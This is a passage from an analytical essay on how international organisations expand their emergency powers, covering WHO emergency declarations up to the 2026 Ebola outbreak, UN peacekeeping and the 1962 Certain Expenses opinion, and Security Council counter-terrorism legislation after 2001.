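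These reforms did not remove the reason for delay, which is that governments often respond to a declaration by closing borders, so it may harm the affected country while mainly protecting others. When Ebola broke out in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, the Emergency Committee advised against a declaration three times, and Congo's health ministry lobbied against one. WHO declared an emergency only in July 2019, after more than 1,600 deaths and a first case in Goma, a city of two million people. Alexandra Phelan, a global health lawyer quoted by TRT World, warned that states might stop reporting outbreaks if they came to see declarations as punishment.

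### COVID-19 and mpox

The Emergency Committee on COVID-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split over whether there was an emergency. On 30 January it agreed that there was, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one that day, when authorities knew of fewer than 100 cases outside China. WHO advised against restrictions on travel and trade, but governments imposed them. Many did little else until 11 March, when WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal meaning in the Regulations.

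An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought WHO could have declared the emergency at the committee's first meeting, but put more blame on governments that wasted February. WHO later estimated that the pandemic had led to almost 15 million deaths. *Post pandemic reform discussions in international health law* (2024) cites this figure in explaining why states reopened the Regulations.

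Until 2022 every Director-General had followed the Emergency Committee's advice on whether to declare an emergency, so in practice the committee had a veto that the Regulations did not give it. In July 2022 its members could not reach consensus on mpox, a viral disease then spreading in dozens of countries. Nine opposed a declaration and six supported one, but the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency.

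The 2005 regulations plainly allowed this, so it was not an overreach, but it showed how much room they left for a more assertive Director-General. The decision also addressed one of the complaints from 2009, because Tedros announced the division of opinion and took personal responsibility for the choice.

### The emergency trap

Lawful emergency powers may encourage an organisation to find more emergencies, which Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen call the "emergency trap". Once an organisation has such powers, it can more easily treat a problem as a global security threat, because it no longer has to break any rules to respond. It also has more reason to do so, because an emergency gives its executive wider discretion. Their main example is the path from SARS to the 2005 Regulations and then to the influenza declaration of 2009.

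They would keep the powers but limit them with constitutional checks, such as legal review, a separation of powers and more transparency. They do not think the answer is to persuade people that diseases are less threatening.

WHO's later record fits only part of this theory. WHO did not declare emergencies more and more freely after 2009, as it should have if the trap were strong. It waited too long in 2014 and 2019, and its committee on Middle East respiratory syndrome, a disease related to SARS, met ten times between 2013 and 2015 without advising a declaration. Emergency powers give an organisation discretion, but they also have drawbacks, above all the anger of affected governments.

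The theory does better at explaining why emergencies last. WHO declared polio an emergency in May 2014 and was still renewing its temporary recommendations more than eleven years later. These renewals are hard to reconcile with the rule that such recommendations end by the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. Members have tolerated them, probably because few governments want to be seen obstructing polio eradication.

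Heath, an American lawyer, raises a different problem. WHO asks states to defer to its expertise, but declaring an emergency is also a political decision, because it means weighing lives against trade and one country's interests against those of others. Experts have no special authority to make those judgements. Heath thinks WHO's procedures make this tension worse, because a fairly insulated group of advisers shapes decisions that the organisation then cannot justify on either scientific or political grounds.

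Heath proposes three principles for designing better procedures. "Managed decentralization" would spread decisions among several bodies while keeping them coordinated. "Epistemic openness" would let in knowledge from outside the usual circle of experts, and "forced dissent" would make sure someone argues the opposing case. Any of these could slow decisions, which is a drawback in an epidemic.

A duty to hear the case for declaring an emergency has one clear advantage over legal review. A court or review body can strike down a declaration, but it has nothing to review if officials never make one. Such a duty would have helped during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, when Médecins Sans Frontières, a charity whose staff were treating patients, was warning by June that the epidemic was out of control.

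### The 2024 amendments

The World Health Assembly adopted a set of amendments to the Regulations on 1 June 2024, and they took effect on 19 September 2025. Their best-known addition is a "pandemic emergency", a new top level of alert. To qualify, an event must first be a PHEIC that a communicable disease has caused. It must also meet four further conditions, and for the first three a high risk is enough:

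1. The disease spreads widely to and within several states.
2. It exceeds what health systems in those states can handle.
3. It causes substantial social or economic disruption.
4. It requires rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action, involving the whole of government and society.

The new level gives the Director-General hardly any new power. The recommendations that follow are still only advice, and they expire as quickly as before. During the negotiations India proposed deleting "non-binding" from the definition of a recommendation, but the members kept it. They also dropped a proposed early alert below the level of a PHEIC, which might have eased the all-or-nothing choice that WHO faced in January 2020.

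Some smaller changes matter more to how WHO uses its power. When a government refuses help in assessing a serious outbreak, WHO "should" now share what it knows with other states, where the old text had "may". The Director-General must now tell all states who sits on the Emergency Committee and what evidence supports each recommendation. WHO had been publishing the names since the influenza controversy, so member states were writing an existing practice into law, some fifteen years after the secrecy that prompted it.

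### Rejections and withdrawals

States had until 19 July 2025 to opt out of the amendments. The United States rejected them on 18 July, according to Reuters' *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). A year earlier, under a different president, the United States had joined the consensus to adopt them. The State Department said then that the amendments maintained "full respect for sovereignty of individual states", according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*.

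A few other governments, including those of Italy and Israel, also rejected the amendments. Italy did so although the Council of the European Union (2025) had invited EU members to accept them without reservations, at least where common EU rules applied. South Centre (2025), a think tank that developing countries set up, says that most of these states wanted to assert national sovereignty over health, and calls the rejection misguided. It is right about the text, because the amendments give WHO no power to order a government to do anything. But a government may also object to the pressure that even non-binding recommendations create.

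The United States went further and left WHO. President Donald Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, citing WHO's handling of COVID-19 and the size of American contributions, and it took effect a year later. WHO's constitution has no provision for leaving, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to withdraw on a year's notice. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave too.

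The Soviet Union and its allies set a precedent for leaving WHO when they stopped taking part from 1949. They began to return in the mid-1950s. The American exit is more serious because the United States was WHO's largest funder, but it did not change the emergency powers, which still apply among the remaining members. A state that wanted to narrow those powers would have had more influence by staying.

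### Ebola and hantavirus in 2026

The amended Regulations had their first severe test in May 2026, when Ebola broke out again in eastern Congo. The cause was the rare Bundibugyo virus, for which there was no approved vaccine or treatment. On 17 May, Tedros declared a PHEIC before convening an Emergency Committee. He told a WHO briefing on 20 May that no Director-General had done that before.

WHO's formal statement, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), addressed each criterion in turn. The event was extraordinary because eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive and clusters of unexplained deaths suggested a much larger outbreak. It threatened other states because two travellers from Congo had already fallen ill in Kampala, Uganda. It also needed international coordination. Tedros decided that the outbreak, the first that WHO had assessed against the new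 "pandemic emergency" level, did not qualify as one.

It is debatable whether the Regulations allow a declaration before the committee meets. Under Article 12, if the Director-General and the affected states agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General seeks the committee's view on recommendations, which suggests that the declaration need not wait for the committee. But the same article lists the committee's advice among the factors the Director-General must consider when deciding whether there is an emergency. Nearly all of this wording dates from 2005, so what changed in 2026 was how Tedros interpreted the rules.

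Any defect was short-lived. Tedros had consulted Congo and Uganda beforehand, and the committee met on 19 May and agreed with both parts of the decision. As with SARS, though on a much smaller scale, the Director-General acted first and the body normally consulted beforehand approved afterwards. If later Directors-General do the same and no state objects, the committee's role before a decision will be much weaker than most readers of the 2005 text assumed.

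Tedros also waited for the committee before issuing formal recommendations, and published only "WHO advice" in the meantime. WHO published the recommendations on 22 May in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026). It asked states to discourage travel to the affected areas, much as it had done in 2003 when it provoked China and Canada, but did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers. The United States, by then outside WHO, had already restricted entry, according to HealthDay's *Ebola Outbreaks in Africa Trigger Global Health Emergency, U.S. Travel Warnings* (2026).

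The three-month limit has at least forced WHO to reconsider its advice regularly. The committee met again on 18 August, and WHO issued new recommendations on 24 August in its *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026). WHO updated them again on 27 November, after a third meeting.

The early alarm did not stop the epidemic. WHO knew of 80 suspected deaths in Congo when it made the declaration, far fewer than in 2014 or 2019. By 17 November 2026, it was reporting more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. When the committee held its second meeting, Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July, and WHO praised its rapid control of the disease in its report of the meeting. The two countries faced very different outbreaks, so the comparison is loose. The declaration could not change the conditions in Ituri, the Congolese province where the outbreak was first concentrated.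 Ituri was a war zone with a highly mobile population, and the virus had been circulating there for some time before anyone detected it. The American withdrawal also made the response harder, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *Igencsak aggódik a WHO főigazgatója a kongói ebola-járvány mértéke és terjedési sebessége* (2026).

A smaller outbreak that spring needed only the routine parts of the Regulations. The Katy News' *Hantavirus cluster linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-country* (2026), a reprint of a WHO notice, describes how the United Kingdom told WHO on 2 May about severe respiratory illness on the *Hondius*, a Dutch-flagged cruise ship. The cause was Andes hantavirus, a rodent virus that can occasionally pass between people. WHO judged the global risk low, helped get the passengers home from the Canary Islands and apparently saw no need to declare an emergency.

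Health authorities followed more than 650 contacts in 33 countries and territories during a hantavirus outbreak linked to a ship (Çakırtekin, 2026, *WHO announces hantavirus outbreak over*). The outbreak ended on 2 July with 13 cases and three deaths. Governments reported quickly and shared information about travellers, which they had often failed to do before 2005. This was an easier test of this cooperation than Ebola in Congo because the ship's operator knew who had been on board.

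### The Pandemic Agreement

Alongside the amendments, WHO's members negotiated a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. It deals mainly with preparing for pandemics and sharing the means to fight them. It is an ordinary treaty and will enter into force only if 60 states ratify it.

Campaigners in several countries had claimed that the treaty would let WHO impose lockdowns. The negotiators responded with an unusually blunt clause, which states that nothing in the agreement gives WHO's secretariat, including the Director-General, any authority to order or change national laws or policies. It specifically rules out requiring states to ban travellers, mandate vaccines or impose lockdowns. WHO had none of these powers anyway, but the clause makes it much harder for a future Director-General to claim them as implied powers, because an express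 denial leaves little room to infer them from purpose.

States cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Under the annex, countries would supply samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens and in return get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The members missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Euronews' *WHO chief* (2026) reports that Tedros has cited outbreaks in 2026 as a reason to hurry. SARS helped WHO break a similar deadlock in 2003.

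The annex could make the Director-General's choice of alert level matter far more. In a pandemic emergency, the agreement aims to give WHO rapid access to a fifth of the vaccines, treatments and tests that participating manufacturers produce, at least half of it donated. What manufacturers would owe in a lesser emergency is still disputed. Under the annex, Congo might therefore have received much less during the 2026 Ebola epidemic, which Tedros classed as a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency.

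Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, describes how this divided the talks in September. Many countries, most of them rich, wanted states to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Some rich countries also wanted access to pathogens that might cause only a PHEIC, but would not promise health products in return at that stage. A delegate from a developing country said governments like theirs could not accept a duty to share without that promise.

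## The United Nations and peacekeeping, 1950 to 1965

While WHO's members wrote most of the powers it had used during SARS into binding rules within two years, the United Nations acquired the power to send peacekeepers without any change to its founding treaty, the UN Charter. The Charter never mentions peacekeeping, yet the UN has run more than 70 peacekeeping operations. Their legal basis is mostly what member states have done since 1956, together with an advisory opinion that some of those states rejected.

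### The Council, the Assembly and the veto

The Charter divides work on peace and security between the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Council has "primary responsibility" and alone can order coercive action against a state. The Assembly, in which every member has one vote, can discuss threats to peace and recommend measures. Article 11 requires the Assembly to refer any question that needs "action" to the Council. Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute that the Council is handling, unless the Council asks for them.

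The Council's five permanent members are China, France, Russia (until 1991 the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. Each can veto any Council decision that is not procedural. The founders expected member states to promise troops to the Council in agreements under Article 43, but the Cold War set in and no state signed one.

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the UN Security Council could recommend military help only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet delegate returned in August and blocked further decisions. The United States then took the problem to the UN General Assembly, which passed the resolution *Uniting for peace* (1950) by 52 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions.

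Under this resolution, if a veto keeps the Council from dealing with an apparent threat to peace, the Assembly takes up the matter at once and may recommend collective measures. These can include armed force if a state has already broken the peace. If the Assembly is not in session, it can meet within 24 hours in an emergency special session. A majority of UN members can call one. Any seven of the Council's then eleven members could also call one, and the veto does not apply to the Council's call.

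The Soviet government saw this as an attempt to amend the Charter by majority vote. Supporters could reply that the Assembly was only making recommendations. That reply is convincing when the Assembly recommends a ceasefire, but much less so when it recommends armed force, which is hard to distinguish from the "action" that the Charter reserves for the Council.

### Suez and the first UN force

In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, whose main shareholders were British and French. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October under a secret plan with Britain and France, and those two countries then vetoed the Council's attempts to stop the fighting. On 31 October seven members of the Council voted to call the Assembly's first emergency special session. Britain and France voted against the call but could not veto it. The United Nations Audiovisual Library of International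 Law's *Unión pro paz* (2008) records that both had co-sponsored the draft of the 1950 resolution.

The Assembly called for a ceasefire and a withdrawal on 2 November. Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, argued that a ceasefire would need a force to supervise it. On 4 November the Assembly gave Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld 48 hours to produce a plan for the force, according to UN News' *Stories from the UN Archive* (2024). He delivered a first report the same day. The Assembly set up a command on 5 November and approved the guiding principles on 7 November. The first soldiers of the UN Emergency Force (UNEF) reached Egypt on 15 November.

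Hammarskjöld kept the force within narrow limits. The Assembly could create it if the countries supplying troops consented, but could not station it in any country without that country's consent. The troops would help keep things quiet while the invaders left, and would not control territory. None would come from permanent members of the Security Council. A later agreement between the UN and Egypt, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)*, records that Egypt had accepted the force "in exercise of its sovereign rights". Israel refused to have UNEF on its territory, so the force stayed on the Egyptian side of the line.

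In Kreuder-Sonnen's terms, this was a large leap on the horizontal dimension, since the Assembly and the Secretary-General took on work that the founders had meant for the Council. The leap was small on the vertical dimension because no state had to admit foreign soldiers without its consent.

No state voted against the resolutions that created UNEF, but some had objections. *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Koretsky* (1962) quotes the Soviet explanation for abstaining. The Soviet delegation thought that a force that bypassed the Security Council was contrary to the Charter, but did not vote against it because Egypt, the victim of aggression, had been "compelled to agree". The Soviet Union therefore tolerated this operation but expressly declined to accept the Assembly's power to create others.

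The British and French troops left by 22 December and the Israelis by 8 March 1957, according to UN Peacekeeping. American financial pressure on Britain probably did more to end the invasion than UNEF did, but the force gave the invaders a respectable way to leave.

Because the force depended on Egypt's consent, Secretary-General U Thant withdrew it when Egypt asked him to in May 1967, and Egypt and Israel were at war within three weeks.

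### The Congo and the unpaid bills

Hammarskjöld first suggested that countries supplying troops should pay for the troops' salaries and equipment, and that the UN should cover the rest from outside its normal budget. In December 1956 the Assembly decided instead to divide the first $10 million among all members, in the same proportions as their ordinary contributions. The Soviet Union refused to pay, arguing that the aggressors should bear the cost.

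The dispute became serious only in 1960, with a much larger operation in the Congo. In July the newly independent country's army mutinied and Belgium sent in troops. At the Congolese government's request, the Council authorised Hammarskjöld to provide military assistance, without a dissenting vote. By September the country's president and prime minister had each tried to dismiss the other, so it was no longer clear whose consent counted. The Soviet Union, which backed the prime minister, turned against the operation. The UN force grew to nearly 20,000 soldiers and eventually fought to end the secession of Katanga, a mining province.

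For the first ten months of 1961, the Assembly set aside $100 million for the Congo, more than the UN's regular budget for the whole year. *Dissenting Opinion of President Winiarski* (1962) reports that at the end of 1961, 21 member states had paid their share for those months and 78 had not. Many of the 78 were probably poor or just slow to pay, but the UN was running out of money. In December 1961 the Assembly authorised a bond issue and asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion.

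### The Certain Expenses opinion

Article 17 of the Charter obliges member states to bear "the expenses of the Organization" as the Assembly apportions them. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the money it had authorised for UNEF and the Congo counted as such. France wanted the court to decide first whether that spending conformed with the Charter. The Assembly rejected this proposal, but the court held that it was still free to consider the question.

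In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), nine of the International Court of Justice's fourteen judges held that the costs of peacekeeping in the Middle East and the Congo were "expenses of the Organization" under Article 17 of the UN Charter. They began with the text, rejecting opponents' argument that the article covered only regular administrative costs. The drafters had used the word "administrative" in the same article for the budgets of specialised agencies such as WHO, but not for the UN's own budget, and the judges saw no reason to add it.

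A harder objection was that peace and security were the Security Council's responsibility alone. The majority replied that the Council's responsibility is primary but not exclusive, and that the "action" Article 11 reserves for it means coercive action. The Assembly may therefore organise peacekeeping at the request of the states concerned, or with their consent. Egypt's consent had made UNEF politically tolerable, and under this reasoning it also made the force lawful. The judges admitted that, without consent, the Assembly's instruction to "secure" the ceasefire might have suggested enforcement.

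The most consequential part of the opinion concerns the UN's purposes. Spending outside those purposes could not be an expense of the organisation. But where the UN can reasonably say that an action was appropriate to fulfil one of its stated purposes, "the presumption is that such action is not ultra vires the Organization". If the wrong organ took the action, that is an irregularity inside the UN, and the UN may still owe the money, just as an agent who exceeds instructions can sometimes bind a company. The majority justified this leniency on the practical ground that the Charter contains no procedure for testing whether a UN decision is valid.

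On the Congo, critics said that Hammarskjöld had usurped the Council's role by choosing which states would send troops. The judges pointed out that the Council had commended him within days, confirmed his authority in August 1960 and reaffirmed its resolutions the following year. They therefore found it impossible to say that he had usurped its role. Their ruling is consistent with the same court's later warning, in the nuclear weapons case, that correct procedure cannot cure an *ultra vires* act. The Council was approving actions that had supposedly infringed its own powers, and it could have authorized them beforehand.

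### The dissents

Winiarski, the Polish judge who was then the court's president, thought the majority had put far too much weight on the UN's purposes. Those purposes are extremely broad, and pursuing one of them does not make every means lawful. The Charter's drafters had preferred to give up some useful action rather than upset the balance between the organs, as the veto shows. Winiarski accepted that unopposed practice can eventually change a treaty rule, but members had argued from the start about who should pay for UNEF. He also asked how a recommendation, which binds only the states that accept it, could oblige the others to pay for carrying it out.

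Koretsky, the Soviet judge, argued that the Charter provides for national forces at the Council's disposal but does not provide for a UN force. He also thought the question was so political that the judges should have refused to answer it. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bustamante*, Bustamante (1962) gave only a conditional reply because he thought the answer depended on whether the resolutions behind the spending conformed with the Charter.

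The nine judges in the majority also did not fully agree. The Greek judge, Spiropoulos, agreed that members had to pay but expressed no view on whether the operations were lawful. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice*, Fitzmaurice doubted that an act by the wrong organ could be disregarded so easily in deciding what members owed. He reasoned that if a treaty gives a function exclusively to one organ, that organ's composition must matter. He voted with the majority because he found that the Charter's provisions on peacekeeping did not divide functions so rigidly between organs.

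Fitzmaurice's doubt seems right. The Soviet Union and France had joined an organisation in which they could veto the use of force, and it was a serious irregularity if a body without a veto could make them pay for it. Winiarski is also right about purposes, because almost any measure can be linked to peace and security, including the far more intrusive ones the Council adopted after 11 September 2001. The majority did not say what would rebut its presumption. The ruling on UNEF is easier to accept because it can rest on consent alone.

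### A session without votes

The opinion was advisory and bound nobody. The judges decided only that the costs were expenses of the UN, and did not rule on how the Assembly should divide them. The Assembly accepted the opinion in December 1962 by 76 votes to 17, with 8 abstentions. According to UN records of the debate in the Assembly's budget committee, one delegation objected that official approval would turn the judges' advice into a binding decision, and another repeated at the next meeting that operations contrary to the Charter could not create debts.

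The Soviet Union continued to withhold its share of the costs of both UNEF and the Congo force. France had paid for UNEF but refused to pay for the Congo force. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member whose arrears equal two years of contributions "shall have no vote" in the Assembly, unless circumstances beyond its control prevent it from paying. The Soviet Union passed that limit in 1964 and France in January 1965.

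The United States insisted on the penalty, and the Soviet Union hinted that it would leave the UN. To avoid a confrontation, the Assembly that opened in December 1964 handled only business it could agree on without voting. Albania forced a single procedural vote in February 1965. That August, the American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, announced that the United States would stop insisting on the penalty but reserved the right to make similar exceptions for itself. The Assembly agreed not to raise Article 19 over the two forces and resumed voting in September.

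Members could still lose their votes over other debts, and weaker debtors did, including Iran and Venezuela in January 2022. But the members had shown that they would not impose this penalty on a great power that refused on principle to pay for peacekeeping. After expanding what the Assembly could spend, practice had now reduced what it could collect. Large contributors can still do great damage by not paying, whatever their reasons. In February 2026, UNN's *UN General Assembly resumes emergency session on Russian aggression against Ukraine* (2026) reported that the United States had paid only about $160 million of a debt of more than $4 billion.

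### What the members accepted

Peacekeeping itself became routine. The Soviet Union and France voted for a second UN Emergency Force in 1973, and in the late 1980s the Soviet Union began paying off its old peacekeeping debts. By then hardly any government disputed that the UN could send peacekeepers to a country that agreed to have them.

But the Security Council created the 1973 force, as it has nearly all later ones, so the permanent members could veto it. After UNEF, the Assembly authorised only one more armed force, a small one for West New Guinea in 1962, and Indonesia and the Netherlands paid for it. The members accepted peacekeeping, but in practice they returned control of it to the Council, which the Charter had put in charge. Practice and a court opinion made peacekeeping lawful, but the Assembly has hardly used the power it exercised in 1956 to create a force and charge all members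 for it.

Suez was also an unusually favourable case. Britain and France were permanent members of the Security Council, which makes them odd targets for a sudden expansion of UN authority, but the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted them out of Egypt. The two superpowers disagreed over the Congo, and the Soviet Union would not pay for the operation there even though the Council had repeatedly approved it.

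The 1950 procedure is still in use. The tenth emergency special session, on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, opened in 1997 and has never formally closed. The eleventh began in February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and vetoed a Council resolution condemning the invasion. Russia voted against calling the session but could not block it, and 141 states then backed a demand that Russia withdraw, which it ignored. The Assembly resumed that session in February 2026 at the request of Ukraine and Latvia.

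Johnson (2014) asks in *Uniting for Peace* whether the 1950 resolution still serves any purpose, since the Assembly can act after a veto without it. That follows from the 1962 opinion, which found that the Assembly's powers come from the Charter itself. The resolution still offers a quick way to call a meeting and, after more than seventy years of use, a procedure that governments recognise.

A veto in late 2026 raised the question of whether the Assembly would again go beyond recommendations. On 30 October Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara that would have replaced the UN's peacekeeping mission there with a political one. A Russian draft to extend the existing mission then failed with three votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions (Boston 25 News, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). The mission's mandate ran out after 35 years.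 In November, Gaston argued in *Beyond the Veto* that the Assembly should use its own powers to preserve functions such as monitoring the ceasefire line. The 1962 opinion supports the Assembly's right to do so with the consent of the states concerned, but any new mission would again need members willing to pay for it.

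## The Security Council after 11 September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council began to make general law for every state, and it froze the assets of named individuals who had no way to contest the decision. Governments complained that the Council was taking over their work, much as the Soviet Union had objected in the 1960s that the General Assembly had taken over the Council's. The United States and most of the other permanent members wanted the Council to keep both powers. It went on making general law with less and less protest, but it had to accept limits on its power to freeze individuals' assets.

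### Resolution 1373

The Council adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks. The vote was unanimous and took place at a night meeting, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). American officials had written most of the text, with some British help, and the Council held no public debate on it. Kreuder-Sonnen quotes Andrés Franco, then deputy ambassador of Colombia, a Council member: "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?"

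The resolution required every state to make it a crime to raise or provide money for terrorism, to freeze without delay the assets of people involved in it, and to tighten border controls. A new committee would collect reports from governments on the steps they had taken.

Lawyers called Resolution 1373 legislation because its duties applied to all states, had no end date and did not depend on any particular conflict. The Council had issued binding orders before, such as the trade embargo on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But *The Security Council as World Legislator* (Marschik, 2005) points out that until 2001 even the Council's more inventive measures, such as war crimes tribunals, concerned a conflict in a specific territory. Resolution 1373 treated international terrorism in general as the threat.

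Much of the resolution's content came from a 1999 treaty, the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism. Only four states had joined the treaty by September 2001, according to Musmeci's *Taking Stock* (2023). The Council made some of the treaty's main provisions binding on all 189 UN members. By 2023 the convention had 188 parties, an increase Musmeci credits to the resolution. That is plausible, since a government that already had to pass the laws gave up little by joining.

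The United States had few laws to change because the resolution largely extended existing US law to other countries. Kreuder-Sonnen reports that the consequences were worst in smaller developing countries, where governments used the new duties against domestic opposition.

### The defence under Chapter VII

The permanent members have always maintained that Chapter VII of the UN Charter already allowed this, and the text gives them a good deal of support. Article 39 requires the Council to determine the existence of "any threat to the peace", without limiting where the threat comes from. Article 41 lets the Council choose measures short of force, and lists some only as examples. Under Article 25, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions.

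Musmeci sets out this reading but rejects it, arguing that Chapter VII allows the Council to enforce the peace in specific situations, while the Charter leaves general principles and the development of international law to the General Assembly. Wang (2025) takes a middle position in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*. Wang denies that the Council has acquired legislative power and sees the resolutions as a misuse of its existing powers, but holds that they are binding and not *ultra vires*.

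The Charter's wording supports the Council, as does the presumption in the 1962 opinion on peacekeeping costs that an act appropriate to the UN's purposes is within its powers. But history supports the critics, because the Council had used Chapter VII for more than fifty years to deal with particular crises. States that joined the UN on that understanding can hardly have expected fifteen governments to write criminal law for them.

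No international court has settled the matter, so the answer depends largely on how the members reacted. In September 2001 they had no chance to react before the vote. Those that spoke at later meetings mostly praised the resolution, but the attacks were so recent that their praise is weak evidence of what powers they thought the Council had.

### The open debate on Resolution 1540

A better test came in 2004. In September 2003 President George W. Bush had asked the Council for a resolution to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. The five permanent members worked on a draft among themselves for about five months. Six states outside the Council, including Canada, Mexico and South Africa, then asked for an open debate.

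The verbatim record of that debate, the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), shows that more than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak, and the chair limited them to four minutes each. Hardly anyone disputed the danger, or that the existing treaties, which deal mainly with states, left a gap. Speakers disagreed about whether the Council should fill it.

India said the Council was assuming "new and wider powers of legislation" and would both define the rules and monitor compliance with them. "But who will monitor the monitors?" its delegate asked. Pakistan doubted that the Council had the right to prescribe laws to member states. It also thought a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes was a poor choice to oversee non-proliferation. Brazil wanted the text to respect the independence of national legislatures and saw no need to invoke Chapter VII, since Article 25 already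 makes the Council's decisions binding. Speaking for Iran, Danesh-Yazdi argued in *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation* that the Charter does not let the Council act as "a global legislature".

Some of these governments also had their own interests to protect. India and Pakistan had nuclear weapons and had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Pakistan had just broken up a smuggling network that involved its nationals. But states with no such interest shared the concern. New Zealand, a strong supporter of disarmament, warned against any impression that a small group was drafting laws for everyone else in private.

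South Africa raised the practical objection that the draft did not list the controlled materials, many of which have ordinary uses in hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics. Existing treaties and export-control groups had such lists, and the Council was saving time partly by not writing its own.

The sponsors replied mainly that the matter was urgent. Britain said that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority, and Russia said the Council had a duty as well as a right to act. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal but thought it could take years. Algeria accepted the argument, but its delegate said that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, so the Council was acting "in an exceptional manner".

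### What the objectors won

The sponsors revised the text three times. When the Council voted on 28 April 2004, Pakistan's delegate listed the changes that had allowed Pakistan to vote in favour. The record of the vote, the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), includes these:

- Each state would decide for itself what specific laws to pass.
- No state would have to join a treaty it had stayed out of.
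- The word "henceforth" made clear that the resolution did not apply to past events.
- The committee monitoring compliance would last no longer than two years.

China had also got a reference to interdiction (the interception of suspect cargo) removed. Other requests failed, and the resolution stayed under Chapter VII, without the call for an early treaty that Algeria had wanted.

All fifteen members voted in favour without agreeing that the Council may legislate. Pakistan said, while explaining its vote, that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", and Algeria repeated that this was an exception. Many of the other objectors, including India, had no vote. Spain, a sponsor, said openly that the Council was legislating for the entire international community. The Philippines, another sponsor, had told the Council six days before the vote that "those who are bound should be heard", but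 it thought the gap in the law should override any "legal niceties".

Musmeci seems right to conclude that the debate rules out any claim of acquiescence, because several states had said the practice must not become regular. The concessions were real, but they limited only what the Council demanded on this occasion, not its claim to the power. The time limit did not hold either, as the Council has repeatedly renewed the committee's mandate, most recently until November 2032. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a treaty on nuclear terrorism, but the Council kept its own rules.

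### Acceptance by repetition

By 2014, thousands of people were travelling to Syria and Iraq to join the Islamic State group (ISIL). That September, at a meeting chaired by President Barack Obama, the Council adopted Resolution 2178, which required states to make it a crime to travel abroad to commit or train for terrorism, or to pay for someone else to do so. Musmeci notes that no existing treaty dealt with these "foreign terrorist fighters", so this time the Council was writing new rules. More than 100 states endorsed them.

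Resolution 2396, of December 2017, required states to collect advance information about airline passengers and to develop systems for using booking records and biometric data such as fingerprints. Sixty-six states sponsored it. Musmeci finds only one critic, Egypt, which complained about the prescriptive language and the "new and costly obligations". Egypt objected to the resolution's contents, whereas the objectors of 2004 had questioned the Council's right to act.

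Musmeci argues from this record that the resolutions are now subsequent practice, later conduct that can settle a treaty's meaning. On this view, UN members agree that Article 41 allows the Council to make general law, but only against terrorism. The limit is sensible, given how much resistance Resolution 1540 met when the Council extended its law-making to weapons.

This argument has a gap, though, because the International Law Commission looks for agreement among all the parties, while Musmeci counts sponsors and speakers at Council meetings. Even 100 sponsors are little more than half of the UN's 193 members. The silence of the rest is some evidence of acceptance, since governments had known since 2001 what the Council was doing and had shown in 2004 that they were willing to object. The record is good evidence that states tolerate the practice, but weaker evidence that they agree on what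 the Charter means.

States also had a selfish reason to accept the resolutions. The Council never defined terrorism, and Musmeci suggests that some governments welcomed the resolutions as cover for cracking down on dissent. If so, some of the governments that accepted the Council's new power benefited from it, while the people it was used against had no say in accepting it.

Such measures are not automatically repeated. Wang also counts a third early measure, Resolution 1422 of July 2002, as legislation. It shielded peacekeepers from prosecution at the International Criminal Court if they came from states that had not joined the court. The resolution lasted only twelve months, and the Council renewed it once, over strong objections. In 2004 the United States dropped its request for another renewal because it did not have the votes. Resolution 1373 had no end date, so its supporters never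 had to win a second vote to keep it in force.

Wang also thinks the Council has largely stopped legislating in the past decade because it learned from the reaction to Resolution 1540. The Council did still legislate in Resolution 2396 and in another general resolution on terrorist financing in 2019. But Wang is probably right that its power to legislate is unlikely to grow much while the permanent members are so divided.

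### The sanctions lists

The Council's second power began in October 1999, when it imposed sanctions in Resolution 1267 on the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan and were sheltering Osama bin Laden. It extended the sanctions to bin Laden and his associates a year later. In January 2002, after the Taliban had lost power, Resolution 1390 removed the link to Afghanistan, so the sanctions could reach anyone, anywhere, whom the Council associated with al-Qaida.

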